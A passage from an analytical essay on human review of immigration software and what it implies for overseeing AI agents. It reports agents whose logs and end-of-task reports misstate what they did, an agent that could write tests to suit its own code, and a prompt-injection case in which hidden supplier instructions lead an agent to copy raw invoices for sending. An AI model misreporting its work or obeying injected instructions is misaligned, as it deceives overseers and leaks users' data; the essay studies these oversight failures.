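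An obvious objection to removing the tool is that officers would then decide without it, and detention decisions were often arbitrary before the RCA existed. When the tool stopped making recommendations for most low-risk people in New York, supervisors still detained nearly all of them. The RCA also helped the people who sued, because they could show that ICE was detaining nearly everyone its own software rated low risk. Without those ratings, the office could have said that each person was dangerous.

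Green can accept most of this, because he doesn't claim that officers decide well by themselves. He argues that an agency should have to show that its tool and reviewers together do better than the alternatives, including spending the money on something else, such as a prompt hearing before a judge. His reliance on public approval is harder to defend in immigration. Most of the people these tools score can't vote, and an elected government that wants more detention could openly approve a tool that delivers it.

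ICE could at least investigate the disagreement about unaided officers. It could turn off the RCA's recommendations in a random half of its field offices for six months, then compare how many people each half detains and how many of those released abscond. Comparing offices as they are now would not isolate the tool's effect. Their use of it ranges from about a quarter of cases in Denver to all cases in New York, but they also differ in whom they arrest and how their managers think.

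## What carries over to the oversight of more capable AI

An officer who doubts an RCA score can set it aside and read the file. This check works less well when software has written part of the file, as language models now do in American and British immigration casework.

### Language models that write the file

Since May 2025, ICE has used language models in a Palantir product to process tips the public submits online, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. The models write a short English summary of each tip, whatever its original language, and recommend a category from a fixed list. The summary gives analysts an overview before they read the details, and the category helps them find urgent tips sooner. DHS rates the tool as not high-impact.

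Suppose someone writes in Spanish that a neighbour carries a gun to his job as a security guard, and the summary mentions only an armed neighbour. An analyst who reads Spanish can catch the omission in seconds. One who doesn't can translate the full text with a click, but she first needs some reason to doubt the summary. If the model files a report of forced labour under a routine category, the report may wait in a queue however good the analyst is.

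US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides many asylum applications, has used software to interpret applicants' own stories. *Automating Deportation* (Mao, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes Asylum Text Analytics, a program that searched millions of applications for signs of fraud. Applicants never hear about its flags. It is unclear whether the program still runs. Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings From an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security* reports that DHS shut it down by the end of 2024, but Mackler described it in the present tense in August 2026. USCIS may have kept the function under another name, since Alma's *What Employers Should Know About USCIS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes an inventory entry for a model that looks for similar wording across applications.

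An officer can verify a flag for similar wording more easily than a prediction, because she can read the two applications side by side. But she can't tell from the wording why the stories match. The applicants may have bought the same invented story, shared an interpreter, or fled the same massacre.

The UK Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses interview transcripts that can run to more than 50 pages. In a 2024 pilot, caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts in 23 minutes (32 percent) less time than a comparison group, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 26 caseworkers who answered a survey, 23 percent were not fully confident in the summaries, which didn't show where in the transcript each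 statement came from.

The pilot found no effect on the quality of decisions. But the caseworkers saw only summaries that specialists had already passed, so the Home Office tested a safer arrangement than the one it introduced for all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. From then until July, experts checked 0.3 percent of summaries and found a higher error rate than in the pilot, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries, or 22 percent, failed. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so some of these may have failed for minor faults. If the sample is typical, about 220 of every 1,000 summaries would fail, but experts would check only three of the 1,000 and find fewer than one failure on average.

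The Home Office's main safeguard, as the minister Norris told Parliament in *Asylum* (2026), is that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide. The pilot's figures imply that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it, and it is hard to tell whether caseworkers saved that time while still reading everything. They described the summary as a refresher, so they may have read the whole transcript once and then consulted the summary instead of rereading. But if they skipped pages, they could have missed something the summary left out. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions. Better evidence would come from a planted-error test, in which some summaries omit an important fact to see whether caseworkers notice.

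Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth points out that they never see the summary. The UK's borders inspector has reportedly asked Open Rights Group for more information about the tools while choosing next year's inspections. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) adds that the inspector had already found that one tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied".

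### When the evidence comes from the system under review

Caseworkers test an asylum claim partly by comparing the claimant's story with conditions in the country they fled. A second Home Office tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises that country information, and both tools run on the same OpenAI model, according to Open Rights Group. According to a legal opinion quoted by the Electronic Immigration Network, both tools "create new text" instead of just indexing the sources. Caseworkers are supposed to open the full country report as well. A caseworker who relied only on the two summaries would be comparing two texts written by the same model.

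A check is only useful if a wrong summary is less likely to pass it than a right one:

odds of an error after the check = odds before × (chance a wrong summary passes / chance a right summary passes)

Suppose 22 percent of summaries are wrong. If a caseworker checks her decision only against the summary, a wrong summary passes as easily as a right one, so the risk that a summary she has passed is wrong remains 22 percent. If she reads the transcript and passes 20 percent of wrong summaries and 95 percent of right ones (both pass rates are invented), that risk falls to about 6 percent.

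The same problem affects AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps by themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant used it to order food. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed the log, though the cart held only two.

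Developers often rely on the report that a coding agent writes when it finishes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with automatic logs of 355,942 actions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omissions are reasonable, since a report needn't list every file the agent opened, but the reports were no more complete in sessions that later needed human correction. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work it had done. A developer who reads only the report may therefore get the least reliable account when the agent has strayed furthest from its plan.

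### Approving an agent one step at a time

Many agents ask the user for permission before taking a risky action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone proves little, as with ICE's overrides.

Anthropic also commissioned a much more informative test, in which a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in making human review look bad. The testers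 were also working on someone else's project, and people may be more careful with their own files.

People outside the software industry also approve many things they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants approved 40 percent of those seven when the system asked about every action. When a model had already let the routine actions through, they approved 46 percent, even though most of the remaining requests went beyond the task. Approval wasn't always a mistake, because people can welcome something they didn't request. For example, 30 of 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. But 12 of 34 let it read their private messages.

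Each of the five conditions for meaningful review looks different when the reviewer is approving an agent's actions:

| Condition | ICE officer with a detention recommendation | Person approving an agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can override, unless the law requires detention | Can stop any action the agent asks about |
| Information beyond the output | File, interview, a call to a relative | Often only the command |
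| Time | Minutes or hours | Seconds, often dozens of times a day |
| Competence | Knows the law, but not how often the tool is wrong | Developers can read many commands; other users often can't |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Often missing | Usually met, though the work stops |

Reyes, the invented ICE officer, follows the software because she fears blame. The testers had no such reason but still approved most of the dangerous commands. So protecting officers from blame may not be enough if they also have to review a hundred one-line summaries a day.

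Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests. Plans are easier to understand and come up less often, though users may also reject one because they have changed their minds. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. Users can therefore approve fewer steps while paying closer attention to the whole task.

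### Reviewers need independent evidence

The UK summaries and the agents' reports support this claim, and an experiment on approval screens supports it more directly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. When the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor, both the file name and the recipient look fine.

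Eighty volunteers judged requests like this on one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 33 seconds |

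A recorder that the agent could not alter supplied the evidence on the last two screens. Reviewers did much better with that evidence but needed at least twice as long as with the short description. The gain from linking the steps is uncertain because its margin of error includes zero. The experiment varied how much evidence reviewers had but not who had written it, so it can't be used to determine how much the recorder's independence from the agent helped.

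This lesson may not help much with highly capable AI, because people may not understand the evidence even when they have it. Reyes can phone a detainee's sister and understand the answer. But if an AI system produces an analysis that no human could have done, its reviewer may have a complete log and still be unable to tell whether the conclusion is right.

### Defaults steer outcomes

At ICE and the Home Office, reviewers have to explain some decisions and not others. An AI agent's approval screen also treats the two choices unequally, because approving lets the work continue and refusing interrupts it. Many users avoid even approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let actions through automatically, in some cases by switching on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything.

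But defaults may matter less with coding agents, and the best reason to think so is that users often change them, while immigration officers couldn't change their software. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking them first. Users may therefore override a cautious default once it annoys them.

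People who set their own defaults don't necessarily choose protective ones. One group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending, deleting, sending and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions the system asked them about.

### Reviewers follow when the owner changes the system

When ICE removed the release recommendation in June 2017, its officers mostly followed the harsher advice. A company can similarly replace the model behind an agent, and a user might keep approving its actions. The planted command gives some support for this, since 86 percent of testers approved it even though the agent's behaviour had suddenly become dangerous.

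However, a single bad command is not a lasting change, and users might resist a lasting change better than ICE's officers did. The officers were already inclined to detain, and they could never see that a particular detention had been needless. A developer doesn't want to lose files and will probably notice when they disappear. The ICE result is more likely to carry over where the harm falls on someone other than the user. For example, if an agency's new model wrongly recommends stopping people's benefits, the official who approves those decisions may never hear what happened to those people.

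### Selection escapes case-by-case review

Mackler reports that ICE plans to hire nearly 30 contractors to watch social media around the clock and has access to software that can analyse more than 8 billion posts a day. That would be about 270 million posts per contractor, so they will read almost only what the software selects. Software may likewise select which of an AI agent's actions a person sees. This can work well, as in Yan's experiment, where the model that handled routine actions referred all seven out-of-bounds actions to the participants.

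The strongest argument against applying this lesson to AI agents is that a computer can log everything an agent does, whereas a border tower leaves no record of the people it missed. An auditor can later check a random sample of the agent's actions that nobody approved.

A log is less useful for finding what the agent failed to do, because it has no entry for a step the agent never took. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to have the agent collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe website. Half of the ten attempts failed, mostly because the agent didn't scroll down to the section with the appetizers. The section's heading was visible, so a reviewer who looked at the page and not just the log could have noticed the gap.

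### Persuasion, help and mechanical checks

All four lessons come largely from simple tools such as the RCA, which added up points. The worst failures, such as the removal of the release recommendation, also resulted from management decisions rather than from the software. ICE's records are therefore good evidence of how an institution can undermine human review, but weak evidence of how reviewers would cope with a misleading system.

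Unlike a risk score, a more capable system could argue persuasively for a wrong answer. In the browser-agent studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process seemed "reasonable". The researchers then designed a clearer display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the old display.

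The same abilities could also help reviewers. A second model could compare an asylum summary with the transcript and list every missing passage by page number. The caseworker could then look up each page, so she wouldn't have to trust either model. Letting the second model decide whether the summary is accurate would be riskier. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to check agents' claims against their logs, it accepted 37 of 63 claims that a human reader had judged unsupported.

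Some of an agent's work can be checked mechanically. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Osmani describes developers relying less on reading the code themselves and more on evidence such as automated tests, which run the code and compare the result with the expected one. Test results are stronger evidence than the agent's report, unless the agent wrote the tests to suit its own code.

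Immigration files allow fewer checks of this kind. A program could confirm that every quotation in a summary appears in the transcript and that the dates agree, but it couldn't determine whether an omitted passage mattered or whether the claimant was telling the truth. No test on the day of an arrest can show whether the person arrested would have come to a hearing eight months later.
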